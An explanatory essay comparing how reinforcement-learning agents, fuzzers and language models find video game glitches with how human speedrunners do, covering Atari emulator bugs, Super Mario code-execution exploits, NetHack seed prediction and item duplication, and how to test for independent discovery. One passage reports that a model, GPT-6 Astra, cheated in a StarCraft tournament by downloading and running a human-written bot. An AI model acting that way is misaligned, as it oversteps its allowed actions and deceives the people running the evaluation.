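Antithesis (2024) makes the broadest claim of novelty. In an announcement presented partly as an April Fool's joke, the company reports that its fuzzer found several exploits "unknown to human speedrunners". The company lists ten of the games the fuzzer can complete, including Castlevania, Contra and Kirby's Adventure, but names none of the new exploits. It tells readers to be sceptical and promises more detailed posts.

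The company's accounts of Super Mario Bros. and Metroid do not show that agents found any glitch first, because players already knew the glitches described or the company gives too little detail to check them.

The claim is plausible, because a fuzzer that collects unusual states in dozens of games will probably trigger some errors that nobody has written down. But Antithesis does not explain how it established what speedrunners knew, and each game has its own community and records. If the company published the button presses for one of the exploits, runners of that game could replay it and check whether they already knew about it.

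### Errors in the emulator or the research software

Most research on Atari games uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). It combines an emulator with software that reads the score and the number of lives, and decides when a game is over. An error in any of these parts can look like a glitch in the game.

Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents received a reward of about minus one million when their score reached a million in Asterix, Defender or Video Pinball. ALE calculates the reward by subtracting the old score from the new one. If a six-digit counter stands at 999,950 and the player earns 50 points, the counter returns to zero. The reward is then

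0 − 999,950 = −999,950

instead of 50. The counter has simply run out of digits, and the error is to treat this as a loss.

In Asterix, their agent played almost perfectly, but its recorded score kept dropping back to zero, so a weaker agent could have finished with a higher score. None of the 61 games they tested normally gives a reward below −1,000, so they recommend ignoring any reward that low.

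*First return, then explore* describes a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge. A bug in ALE kept the score from exceeding one million, and the Go-Explore team had to fix it before they could compare their agents with the human record, which was then 1.2 million.

They also blame ALE for the bug that kept an agent on its last life from advancing to the next level. An agent trained with this bug might learn to save a spare life for the treasure room. Someone watching could think the agent had found a strange rule in the game, although a player using the original cartridge might never encounter it.

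Toromanoff and colleagues regularly had Battlezone games that never ended. Even after more than 20 hours of random button presses, the agent neither scored nor lost. They attributed this to the emulator. But Atariboy, one of the players who discussed the Q\*bert bug, had seen Battlezone continue after the last life on another machine that imitates the Atari. The two systems may share an emulation error, or the error may be in the game itself, as it was in Q\*bert.

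Emulators can also fail to reproduce a real glitch. A player called quad8 made a tool-assisted run of NES Tetris that got past level 255 in an emulator, using timed presses of the start and select buttons to avoid crashes. When Vi Grey played the same inputs on a real console, the game crashed on level 160. According to biggiemac42, the emulator had not reproduced the crashes accurately.

A single sighting on a real console is not enough evidence of a glitch either, because heat, a knock or a poor contact can disturb the hardware. The Tetris champion Jonas Neubauer once had a game jump straight to the winning screen, which biggiemac42 attributes to such a fault. Someone should therefore repeat a new glitch on the original hardware, preferably on more than one console, before crediting an agent with finding it.

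## What have human glitch hunters found that learning agents have not?

Speedrunners can reprogram several early Super Mario games while playing them, using only the controllers. None of the trained agents described so far learned anything comparable. This glitch, called arbitrary code execution, requires a long series of preparations, most of which seem useless or harmful until the last one is complete. The best-documented case began in 2025, when a casual player's game crashed.

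### A crash in the final level

On 13 March 2025, a player called LuigiSidekick posted clips of the Japanese Super Mario Bros. 2, a 1986 game known in the West as The Lost Levels. One shows the game crashing in the final level, 8-4. According to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip*, LuigiSidekick was playing on a Nintendo Switch, which displayed an error message and returned to the menu. The Gold Split's *Mario's Next ACE* says LuigiSidekick had no connection with speedrunning, so the clip went unnoticed for two weeks.

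On 28 March the speedrunner Simplistic6502 came across a clip of the crash in a chat group about programming the old console. *Submission #9613* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Simplistic6502 traced the crash to an error in the game's code and threecreepio found a way to turn it into a jump to the ending. The team submitted a complete tool-assisted run on 1 April.

Games crash for many reasons. One is that the processor has left the program's code and is executing other data as if they were instructions. A player who can control those data can decide what the console does next.

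### From a firebar to the credits

The easiest explanation of the error comes from 8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues (2025), in *Submission #10076*, who used it in a sister game with almost the same final level. In Super Mario Bros. 2, the chain runs as follows:

1. The game keeps track of moving objects in six slots, five for enemies and platforms and one for special items such as power-ups. The player fills them by leaving enemies alive and opening a power-up block.
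2. A long firebar, a rotating chain of flames, is so big that it needs two slots. After placing the first half, the game looks for a zero, which marks a free slot, to place the second. The programmers forgot to stop this search at the end of the list. If the first half has taken the last free slot, the game carries on into the memory beyond and writes to the first zero it finds.
3. The first time, this zero is an unused byte, so nothing happens.
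4. Level 8-4 is a maze that sends Mario back if he takes a wrong turn. The player does this on purpose to meet the firebar again. The unused byte is no longer zero, so the search continues into the next list, which records the type of each enemy. A green Koopa, a kind of turtle, has type 0. The game overwrites it with $80 plus the number of the slot that holds the firebar's first half, which makes $84 for slot 4.
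5. The game uses an enemy's type to look up the code that moves it. No enemy has type $84, so the lookup goes past the end of the table and sends the processor to address $0747. This is a timer in the console's working memory and not part of the program.
6. The processor executes whatever numbers it finds there. After the timer come two bytes that are zero in this level, and then two bytes that record which buttons the players are pressing on the first and second controllers. Normally the game crashes at this point. The player prevents this by holding B and Select on the second controller, which the processor reads as an instruction to return to the program.
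7. Mario takes damage, which starts the timer. When it reaches $FE, the processor reads the timer and the two zeros as a single instruction, and goes on to the first controller.
8. The buttons on both controllers now form the instruction "jump to the address stored at $008D". The game stores the horizontal positions of Mario's two fireballs there. The player has fired them so that their positions form the address $AA81, which belongs to the code for touching the axe at the end of the game. The ending begins.

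The buttons can form instructions because the console stores each controller as one number. A counts as 128, B as 64, Select as 32, Start as 16, up as 8, down as 4, left as 2 and right as 1. For the jump in the last step, the players need

B + Select + up + down = 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 = 108

on the first controller and

A + up + down + right = 128 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 141

on the second. In hexadecimal these are $6C, the processor's code for this kind of jump, and $8D, the first half of the address. The byte after the controllers is always zero and supplies the other half.

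A standard controller normally prevents players from pressing up and down together, so threecreepio, LeKukie and Niftski devised a different set-up for human runners. About a month after the discovery, Niftski used it in a full run that beat his own world record by more than 12 seconds.

The trick saves little time because it works only in the last level. Early estimates ranged from 10 to 17 seconds. In *Submission #10211*, HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) improved the tool-assisted run to 7 minutes 44.668 seconds, 19.25 seconds faster than the best run without code execution. This is still a large gain in a game whose runners usually compete over fractions of a second.

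### Into the original Super Mario Bros.

The first Super Mario Bros. (1985) contains the same error. When alexyweb and colleagues submitted their run, they wrote that no level in the 1985 game could produce the glitched enemy. threecreepio also thought code execution was impossible there, but decided to check and found a way after about a year. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* covered the result in April 2026.

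threecreepio explains in the players' notes on TASVideos why the run uses the Japanese disk version. Its Minus World differs from the one on the cartridge because the game reads part of its own program as a list of enemies. The level therefore contains many copies of Bowser, the final boss, who takes up two slots, like a long firebar.

From April to October 2025, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies the game would produce. The level is underwater, where enemies don't turn round when they collide and Mario cannot stomp on them. Every attempt was one enemy short. threecreepio complained to the speedrunner Kosmic that everything would work if the level's only Goomba could walk to the right, then remembered that Goombas turn into Buzzy Beetles once the player has finished the game. A Buzzy Beetle turns towards the player when it lands, and this one starts high in the air.

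Getting the beetle into place let players trigger the error, but there was no green Koopa to overwrite. The game instead overwrote a number that records whether the player is standing, jumping or climbing. This sent the processor to the graphics chip's registers, where its behaviour is very hard to predict.

The player OnehundredthCoin had just been studying one of these registers to test emulator accuracy. He heard Kosmic say in a livestream that code execution was extremely close but impossible, and offered to help. He worked out that the processor would read the height of a nearby squid, called a Blooper, and execute it as an instruction. The height is a single byte with only 256 possible values, so he tested them all in his emulator. About 20 changed something in a potentially useful place, and threecreepio looked up each change in a disassembly, a readable listing of the game's code.

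One option got the processor to within 20 bytes of the controller inputs, but no further. Simplistic6502 then pointed out that playing as Luigi instead of Mario would shift some of the changes by one byte. With the Blooper at the right height, the processor combines two numbers bit by bit,

00001010 AND 10011101 = 00001000

and writes the result, 8, to address $9C9C + x, where x is 0 for Mario and 1 for Luigi. For Luigi, this overwrites an instruction in the code for power-ups. The console loads disk games into memory that it can also write to, so the program itself changes.

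The player then resets the game, starts level 3-1 and opens the first power-up block. When the power-up finishes rising, the altered instruction disturbs the record of where the processor should return to, so the processor ends up just before the controller inputs in memory. In twelve frames the players enter twelve instructions, which set the game's state to world 8 with the final castle complete.

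Kosmic got the run to work on a real console at least three times, but it often fails. The clocks of the processor and the graphics chip are slightly offset by a random amount each time the console starts, and consoles also differ from one another.

TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario Bros* lists an earlier code-execution run that OnehundredthCoin made in June 2024. It involved starting a different game and swapping the cartridges, which speedrunning rules normally forbid. The 2026 run was the first without a swap. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* gives 5 minutes 15 seconds for the shortest route, about 20 seconds longer than a human needs to finish the game in the usual way. The group worked on it for a year to find out whether it could be done.

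### How glitch hunters work

Players in *Your glitch discoveries* used many of the same methods on other games. Their discoveries often began by accident. In Monster House, one player forgot to turn off a setting that held buttons down automatically, ran off a cliff and found a way out of the map.

While working on the Game Boy game Trip World, the glitch hunter MUGG noticed in the console's memory that the character's speed changed differently depending on how long the game had been paused. The game lowers the speed only on every 16th frame, so a player who pauses on exactly those frames never slows down.

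MUGG also found glitches by testing for a specific kind of mistake. In Bubble Ghost, the player guides a bubble from room to room. MUGG burst the bubble just as it reached an exit, and it reappeared on the far side of the room. The game had already updated the bubble's entry point for the next room, but the burst kept the bubble in the old room.

Hunters also take tricks from one game to another. As soon as 8BitPlumber and KingKappa heard about the crash in Super Mario Bros. 2, they started work on All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros., a promotional version for a Japanese radio programme. The two games have nearly the same final level, but the enemy type they needed was $83 instead of $84, so they had to get the firebar into a different slot.

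Some discoveries mainly took patience. A glitch in Super Mario Land 2 leads to an area where the game displays its own memory as a landscape, with one block for each address. A player called Andymac mapped the area but kept insisting that there was nothing to gain there. Another player, MUGG, kept breaking blocks because some made the screen flash or lowered the gravity, and eventually found one that makes the game finish as soon as a level starts.

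These are recollections of successes, often made years later, so they make glitch hunting look more efficient than it is. threecreepio's account is more useful because it includes the dead ends. Chance also played a large part in the group's discovery, which depended on a stranger's crash, a remark in a livestream and someone who happened to be studying the right register.

### Search programs written by players

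Makers of tool-assisted runs sometimes use a program for part of the search. In 2022 the player eien86 used one called MultiJaffar on the Nintendo version of Prince of Persia, and described the work on TASVideos. MultiJaffar is a fuzzer that tries different inputs from a given game state, then continues from the states that result. It examined about 350,000 states a second on a 64-core processor.

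eien86 spent around five weeks on the project, finding out where the game stores important values, gathering information about each level and writing scripts to guide the program along a route. When the program discovered a shortcut, eien86 adapted the scripts to it.

The program's most spectacular finds relied on a combination of buttons that the game's programmer seems to have overlooked. Pressing B with left or right makes the hero take a careful step, but no action exists for B with up, so the game uses whatever is stored at some position in memory. This usually freezes or resets the game, but in rare cases it opens an exit from a distance or ends the level. The program discarded the failures, so eien86 could use the glitch without fully understanding it.

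Many of these shortcuts turned out to be false. Another member of the site, Alyosha, compared the processor's steps in two emulators and found that the fast one used for the search skipped an instruction that makes a real console halt. eien86 corrected the emulator and at first excluded the strange button combinations. eien86 later allowed them again for fun, and the program found a way through the floor that also worked in more accurate emulators.

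| Run | Length in frames |
|---|---|
| Best earlier run, made by hand | 58,659 |
| First run with MultiJaffar, with false shortcuts | 44,599 |
| Corrected run | 55,293 |

The corrected run is 3,366 frames (56 seconds) faster than the old one. Two levels with new glitches account for 3,141 of these frames. In one, the game apparently cannot check for collisions with several doors at once, so the hero can jump through a door.

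Blind search can therefore find valuable glitches in a game that experienced players have already optimised. But a person decided which values mattered, which route to improve and which buttons to allow. OnehundredthCoin divided the work similarly, on a much smaller scale, when he used a program to test the 256 values.

### What training set-ups rule out

In principle, code execution would be ideal for an agent trained on score, because an agent that controls the console's memory can set the score to any value. But it would earn no points for the steps leading up to it, such as keeping enemies alive, taking a wrong turn and letting Mario get hurt. An agent rewarded for progress through the level would learn to avoid the last two.

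Even if everything else were in place, random play would be unlikely to complete the final step in Super Mario Bros. 2. The two controllers and the two fireballs each supply one byte. If all four have to match and every value is equally likely, the chance is

(1/256)⁴ = 1/4,294,967,296

This figure is rough, because other combinations may also work and fireball positions are not really random. A program as fast as eien86's could go through that many states in about three and a half hours, so the size of this last search is less of an obstacle than knowing that it would be worth starting there.

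Speedrunners learned where to look from the crash, but an agent would learn very little from it. When the game crashes, the episode ends or the training program has to restart the game. The agent earns no further reward, so training will probably make the crash less common, if it changes the agent's behaviour at all.

The available actions also limit what agents can find. The Super Mario Bros. 2 glitch requires someone to hold buttons on a second controller, while most agents that play alone control only one. Cook and colleagues point out that researchers often simplify the set of actions to focus the search on ordinary moves, which can prevent an agent from finding a glitch. Speedrunners of Resident Evil 7 repeatedly open the graphics menu during a run to change the frame rate limit, but Cook and colleagues knew of no game-playing agent that had been given access to a game's settings. For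 the glitch in the original Super Mario Bros., an agent would also have to finish the game, continue playing and later press the reset button, but many set-ups would end the episode long before that.

Agents often cannot act quickly enough either. According to Cook and colleagues, Super Mario Bros. runs at 59.97 frames a second, but the Mario AI competition asks the agent for a decision only 25 times a second. Each decision therefore lasts

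59.97 / 25 ≈ 2.4 frames

and the agent cannot press a button for just one frame. The players who reprogrammed Super Mario Bros. entered twelve different instructions in twelve frames. In the same time, an agent in the competition could make five decisions, and one that decides every fourth frame, like the Freiburg agents, could make three.

Some agents don't play the original game. Competitions for Pac-Man agents in the 2010s used a researcher's remake, so no agent could reach the "kill screen" where the original breaks down. The Mario competition tests agents on platform games similar to Super Mario Bros. A remake may look the same, but a glitch that depends on which byte comes after the list of enemies will not exist unless the remake arranges its memory the same way.

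Researchers also remove exploits that agents do find, as Go-Explore did with the treasure-room curse. This makes sense if the aim is to measure ordinary play, but it means that agents can rarely build on a glitch as MUGG did.

### What fewer limits would change

An agent without a second controller or a reset button cannot reproduce the Mario glitches, however well it searches, because the task it was given leaves out inputs they require. People had every button available and still took almost 39 years to find the crash in Super Mario Bros. 2.

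A fuzzer with both controllers and control over every frame might well reach the crash. If it kept states with unfamiliar enemy types, it would save the one in which a Koopa turns into type $84. A researcher could then train an agent from starting points further and further from the ending, as Salimans and Chen did with Montezuma's Revenge. But choosing these values and starting points would require much of the knowledge the hunters had to work out for themselves.

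The glitch in the original game would be considerably harder for a learning agent to find. It takes two playthroughs and a reset, and its discoverers relied on the disassembly, their experience with another game, and a detail of the graphics chip that popular emulators got slightly wrong. An agent that receives only screen images and a score has none of this information, so more training time alone would probably not be enough. An agent that can read code could use the disassembly.

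## What changes when an agent can read code and has read about speedrunning?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text and can write prose and code. With the right tools, an agent built on one can read a game's disassembly, run its own programs and read the results, which is close to how threecreepio and eien86 worked. But the model's training text almost certainly includes the wikis and forums where players describe their glitches, so the agent may have already read about a glitch it finds.

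### Discovery or recollection

The Freiburg network started from random weights and had no text about Q\*bert to learn from, so it found its variant of the players' top jump independently. A language model that goes through the wall to the Minus World may just be using a method from a wiki in its training text. Asking the model doesn't settle this, because it has no reliable record of what that text contained.

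In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues looked for signs of such knowledge by asking agents to reach a goal in as few frames as possible. In one version of the test, the agent never sees the screen. It edits a list of button presses, the test software replays the list, and the agent learns whether and when it reached the goal. It then has up to 200 rounds to improve.

One experiment compared agents' results in Pokémon with their results in Tuxemon, a much less famous open-source game of the same type. Starting from a slow recorded run, the best agent reached Pokémon's first gym badge 24.4% faster. In Tuxemon, the best improvement was 5.9%, and four of the eleven models never reached the gym. Kimi K3 led in Pokémon but made no improvement in Tuxemon, while Inkling-Small came last in Pokémon and third in Tuxemon.

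Fujinuma and colleagues infer that the models had read about the popular game. This is plausible, but the starting runs also differed. The Pokémon run included two time-consuming defeats, and Kimi K3's large improvement came from avoiding one of them. The Tuxemon run followed a scripted route and may have had less wasted time to remove.

An agent's mistakes can be better evidence than its successes that it is recalling what it has read. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro, while playing Pokémon, confused two versions of the game and expected to need tea where its version requires soda. An agent with information only about the version it was playing would have had no reason to look for tea.

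An agent may be unable to perform a trick it has read about. GPT-5.6-sol received a 2003 tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros. that players have since beaten. Its training text probably described the newer tricks, yet in 200 rounds the model saved only three of the run's 18,834 frames.

Starting from a finished run may have held the agent back. In the platform game SuperTux, the eight agents that managed to build their own route needed between 1,844 and 2,405 frames. When eleven agents started from a 9,498-frame recording instead, they mostly refined the recorded route, and none got below 8,412 frames.

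### Four agents in Minecraft

Players can finish Minecraft, a building and survival game, by defeating the Ender Dragon. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four of Google DeepMind's agents did this in 27 hours and 14 minutes, writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times. Human speedrunners have done it in under seven minutes in a randomly generated world.

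Instead of pressing buttons, each agent wrote a short program, such as one to walk somewhere and mine all the iron nearby, and a software library called Mineflayer carried it out. The agent then read a text report of what had happened, rather than looking at a screen, and wrote the next program. Mineflayer also gave the agents information that ordinary players don't have, including which blocks lay behind solid rock.

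Some of the agents' work resembled that of a tool-assisted speedrunner. Between attempts at the dragon, they read its internal state from the game, including the number of its current behaviour phase, and wrote rules for fighting it. The dragon sometimes got stuck, and the agents worked out that it would reset if every player left its dimension, the End. They left by jumping into the void, because a player who dies returns to a bed in the ordinary world. Once, all four jumped within six minutes.

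This is a death warp, like the one a trained policy learned in Montezuma's Revenge. But human players use the trick too, so the Minecraft agents may have got it from the model's training data. Faldor and colleagues point out that the model had learned a great deal about Minecraft from that data.

An agent can appear to discover something after many failures when it is only starting to use what it already knew. About 21 hours passed before an agent called auratian pointed out that crystals on top of the pillars kept healing the dragon. Destroying these crystals is a standard part of the fight, so the model had most likely read about them.

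The run provides little evidence about whether these agents could find glitches, because their instructions were to pursue the objective rather than exploit flaws in the environment. A fifth agent watched for such exploits and reported none.

### Predicting NetHack's random numbers

NetHack is a text-based game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon, carry it back up and offer it to a god. The dungeon is different every time, and death is permanent. The source code is public, and enthusiasts often read it to learn how to win.

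In 2019 a bot called SWAGGINZZZ won in 7 minutes and 15 seconds on NAO, a popular public server. It did not learn to play. Its human makers had found a way to predict the game's dice, which pellsson, in *SWAGGINZZZ*, explains:

1. NetHack calculated its random numbers from a starting number, the seed. The same seed always gave the same sequence, and there were 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible seeds.
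2. The team calculated in advance what a character would start with under every seed. They chose the Tourist, who begins with a random amount of gold and many random items, so that the starting inventory and attributes would identify the seed.
3. They sorted the results into a database of about 100 gigabytes. Each comparison halves the number of remaining entries, so finding a seed takes at most log₂(2³²) = 32 comparisons.
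4. With the seed, the bot could run an identical game on its own computer and see what would happen next.
5. Walking into a wall used up a random number without taking any game time. The bot could keep bumping into a wall until the next numbers were favourable, for example until a fountain would grant it a wish.

The bot split the game into phases and tried each one on a copy of the game. If an attempt failed, the bot discarded the copy, moved one random number ahead and tried again. In the final part of the dungeon, it jumped along a fixed route without checking its surroundings, until one attempt got the amulet. A person spent six of the seven minutes moving the character to a suitable fountain in a local copy.

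The retrying was blind, but people had supplied the idea of predicting the random numbers, which was already ten years old. According to NetHackWiki's *Random number generator*, a player called Adeon exploited the numbers in 2009, when the NAO server still took its seed from the clock. NAO then switched to an unpredictable seed, but this did not stop the SWAGGINZZZ team, because they had prepared for every possible seed.

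*Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that a system from Antithesis, whose fuzzer had earlier played Nintendo games, finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. When it succeeds, it typically takes less than two minutes. The user describes parts of the task, and the search fills in the rest. Ryan and colleagues attribute the speed to letting AI agents use this tool. The agents take over some of the work that eien86 did by hand for Prince of Persia.

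A winning path is a recording for one particular dungeon, and the search can return to an earlier state whenever the character dies, so the result is not comparable to an ordinary player winning 80% of games. The company that sells the system reported the result, and no outside check is known. A winning path need not involve a glitch, so the success rate does not measure how well the system finds glitches.

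### A crash that copies items

The best-documented glitch found by a language model is also in NetHack. *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* (Thacker, 2026) describes setting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue to look for bugs in NetHack 5. Within a few hours, the model found a way to crash the game at any moment, which players could use to duplicate items.

The error lies in how the game handles the size of the text window. It stores the width as a number that can go no higher than 32,767, and larger widths wrap round to negative values. A width of 65,529 columns becomes

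65,529 − 65,536 = −7

The game then reserves too little memory for the screen and writes past the end of it. Making the window this wide and then shrinking it again reliably caused a crash.

To copy an item, the player drops it and takes the stairs to another level. The game saves the old level, with the item on the floor, before it updates its record of what the player is carrying. If the player crashes the game between these two steps, recovery combines the new level file with the old inventory record, so the item is both on the floor and in the player's inventory.

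This resembles the glitch hunter MUGG's advice to make two things happen at once, except that the model could look for the gap in the code. Thacker reproduced the whole trick on NAO and copied wands that grant wishes. By Thacker's account, the developers fixed the error, then a way around their first fix, and credited Thacker on the server's main page. This is a first-hand account from the person who benefited, but a repair by the developers is better confirmation than most of the agents' finds have.

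Demo, an experienced player who hunts for security bugs, had come close a year earlier, when he or she asked whether the window's width and height could reach dangerous parts of the code. No earlier record of the complete trick is known, so the model may have been the first to find it. The model still relied on what it had read, since numbers that wrap round are a familiar programming error.

The security firm Calif reached a similar conclusion after Claude, Anthropic's language model, attacked a browser engine. According to the firm, Claude had never seen anyone hack that engine. The firm concluded that Claude needed earlier examples of the same kind of problem, but not of attacks on that engine.

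### No documented case in a commercial game

There is no known, well-documented case of a language model finding a glitch in a commercial game, either by playing it or by reading its decompiled code. Several people have used language models for closely related tasks.

In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis used Claude to turn a console game's machine instructions back into readable code. The blogger Simon Willison identifies the game as Snowboard Kids 2, released for the Nintendo 64 in 1999. The new code must compile to exactly the original instructions, so a program can check the result automatically, but a match doesn't show that the model noticed any errors in the game. Human runners sometimes notice errors while decompiling. In *Potential Methodology of Obtaining a ~30 Second LRT*, a runner describes coming across a possible glitch while decompiling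 a game for a tool-assisted run.

Claude has also found security flaws in networking software that many games use. Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, reports that Fiedler, who wrote the software, had considered it completely secure. Fiedler confirmed and fixed the flaws, so the find is well checked, but they are flaws in shared software rather than glitches in a particular game.

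In a third case, a language model helped someone use a known glitch. The maker of a tool-assisted run of Super Mario World wrote on TASVideos that ChatGPT had helped with the machine code for taking over the game. The method for making the console execute that code came from the player Masterjun.

### What players think of it

There is little evidence of how speedrunning communities have responded to language models. On NAO, Thacker's flood of wishes annoyed other players, who alerted the developers, but the resulting high score of 29,926,212 points stayed on the server's leaderboard. NetHack players have some tolerance for runs like this, and Demo shows a deliberately broken one at their annual tournament nearly every year.

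Marshall, a speedrunning fan, worries in the personal essay *AI* that runners will ask a program for the best route instead of hunting for it. A trained agent for the racing game Trackmania, not a language model, prompted the essay by finding a faster route on a track where the record had stood for six years. Marshall does not object to tool-assisted speedruns, because a person still has to think of the ideas.

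Neighbouring communities have objected to AI for other reasons. In *Team Behind Popular Ocarina Of Time PC Port Admit To Using AI*, Zwiezen (2026) reports on fans' anger at AI-written code in a fan-made version of the game. In *All My Hobbies Are Getting Slopped Up, And It’s Exhausting*, Person (2026) complains that such code is destabilising hobbies like emulation. Both complaints are about the quality and upkeep of software, so they don't show how speedrunners would react to a useful glitch from a language model.

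### What a fair test would need

To test whether a language model can find a glitch independently, researchers need a game whose glitches it cannot have read about, such as one released after its training text ends. Such a game is useful only briefly, because new tricks can enter the next model's training text as soon as players write them up. *Speedrunners Are Breaking Ocarina Of Time Remake In Wild Ways* (Kotzer, 2026) reported on 8 November 2026 that players were already finding new tricks in the remake. A remake is also a poor choice because so much has been written about the original, and some old tricks may still work.

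Researchers could also alter a known game by repairing a famous glitch and planting a different error elsewhere. An agent that keeps trying the famous glitch is probably working from memory. Planting an error also makes a failure more informative, because the researchers know an error exists. If the agent may read the code, they should remove names and comments that point to the planted error.

Neither option removes the agent's general knowledge of how programs go wrong, but neither needs to, because human glitch hunters also carry ideas from one game to the next. The test only has to ensure that nobody has told the agent about this particular glitch.

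The agent must also have no access to the web, because it could look up glitches on a forum. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a bot written by a human. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that it downloaded and ran the bot during a tournament.

Researchers should log everything the agent reads, including searches, files and the game's output. Faldor and colleagues recorded every Minecraft program with its result, all the chat and the server's log. None of the programs made a network request or referred to a web source. But the agents also had a web search tool that they could use without writing a Minecraft program, so checking the programs does not fully establish what the agents had read.

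The instructions have to permit glitches, unlike those in the Minecraft run. For comparison, human glitch hunters should get the same game, code and tools. The researchers should report how many attempts each side made, because in SpeedrunBench the number of times an agent could run the game affected the results more than the choice of model did. Each agent should do the test several times, because a single success could be luck.

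## What can be inferred when agents and people find the same glitch?

The Freiburg agent and human players found nearly the same trick in Q\*bert, jumping off the top of the pyramid so that Coily follows and dies. Perhaps anyone who plays long enough comes across it. Or perhaps the agent and the players were both playing for points, and that led them to the same trick. In other cases, the agent may have learned the glitch from people, or people from the agent.

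The Freiburg network, unlike a language model, cannot have learned the jump from players. It is harder to tell an easy glitch from one that attracts everyone seeking the same reward. Celeste's spike jump is easy from the right starting point. The treasure-room curse in Montezuma's Revenge depended more on the search's selection rules, since it disappeared from Go-Explore's best routes when the researchers changed how the program sorted and chose states.

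Researchers could run a similar comparison for the Q\*bert jump by training new agents that earn a reward only for completing rounds. If these agents used the jump about as often as agents trained on score, a shared interest in points would not be needed to explain why both agents and people found it.

### Repeated discoveries in science

Sociologists have long argued about what it means when several scientists make the same discovery. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, calls such discoveries "multiples" and cites a list of some 150 that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

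Merton adds that enough people must also be paying attention to the problem. Scientists who have never met still respond to many of the same influences, so they are not fully independent. He also points out that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. When several people make the same discovery separately, we can therefore infer that no particular person was necessary, but not that the discovery was easy.

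Researchers can count an agent's failures. They know that 49 of the 100 Go-Explore runs did not end up with the curse as their best route, but nobody knows how many people jumped off the top of Q\*bert's pyramid without learning anything from it. The 100 runs are not independent searchers, though, because they all press buttons in the same way and choose states by the same rules. Their success rate is therefore weak evidence of how easily a different program or a person would find the curse.

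In 1961 Merton proposed the bolder hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery needs special explanation only when one person alone makes it. The blinking platforms in Q\*bert would then be more puzzling than the shared jump, except that FujiSkunk had probably seen them too.

Luck could also produce multiples. Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, summarises two tests of this idea. Suppose many people each have a small chance of making a discovery. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution,

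P(k) = μᵏ × exp(−μ) / k!

where P(k) is the chance that exactly k people make the discovery and μ is the average number who do. If μ is 1, then 37% of possible discoveries have no finder, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more. In 1978 Simonton reported that this distribution accounted for almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. A test a year later, with 579 multiples, gave the most support to chance and the next most to the intellectual climate of the time.

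If this is true of glitches, one that both an agent and a player found could easily have gone undiscovered, and many others have not been found yet.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) disputes the Poisson model. In four collections of multiples, including Merton's and Simonton's, a few discoveries had far more finders than the model predicts. The paper concludes that multiples are not independent, but agrees with Merton that breakthroughs are inevitable. A mixture of easy and difficult discoveries would produce the same pattern even if no finder influenced another.

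Their own collection also depends on a broad definition of "the same discovery". They group papers that displaced the same earlier work, which puts Alonzo Church's lambda calculus together with Alan Turing's machines, although the two are very different pieces of mathematics that answer a similar question.

A list of multiples cannot show how common they are, as Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out. For that, someone has to count the discoveries with only one finder as well. This is possible in structural biology, where researchers submit almost every protein model to a shared database, and there 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery. Clancy estimates that if an idea has a 2 to 3% chance each year of occurring to somebody else, the chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years is between

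0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54 and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

This assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year, which is hard to check because people stop looking for a glitch once they hear that someone has found it. An agent that starts from random weights has no knowledge of earlier discoveries, so researchers can have it search for a glitch decades after players published it.

Clancy also reports that when the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the two sides' papers became less alike each year, judging by their titles. Separate groups evidently do not have to keep finding the same things, so it is worth asking why agents and players sometimes find the same glitches.

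### Estimating how many glitches remain

If two searchers keep finding the same glitches, there are probably few left. If their lists hardly overlap, there are probably many. Ecologists use this reasoning to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then see how many of a second catch carry a mark. The method is called capture–recapture, and its simplest version is the Lincoln–Petersen formula,

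N = n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two samples, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total.

*Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* (Samuel, Sankhulani and colleagues, 2012) applied the method to road deaths in the Lilongwe district of Malawi. Over one year a hospital recorded 97 deaths and the police recorded 143, with 36 people on both lists, so the police had recorded 37% of the hospital's cases. If they had also recorded 37% of all road deaths, the total was about 385, although the two lists together contained only 204 people.

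The simple formula is unreliable for small samples, and if nothing is shared it requires dividing by zero. Chapman's correction avoids this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For Lilongwe it gives 380, the figure Samuel and colleagues published. Security researchers have also used the method. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* credits Dan Geer with using it to ask how many vulnerabilities are still hidden in software.

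### Four answers for Q\*bert

Players in mckafka99's thread named three ways to score without limit in the Atari 2600 version of Q\*bert. They could pass enemies in mid-air, lure Coily across the gap in the pyramid, or jump off the top. The Freiburg agent had two, the jump and the blinking platforms. With one trick in common, Chapman's formula gives

(3 + 1)(2 + 1) / (1 + 1) − 1 = 5

Four of the five are already known, so one would be left to find.

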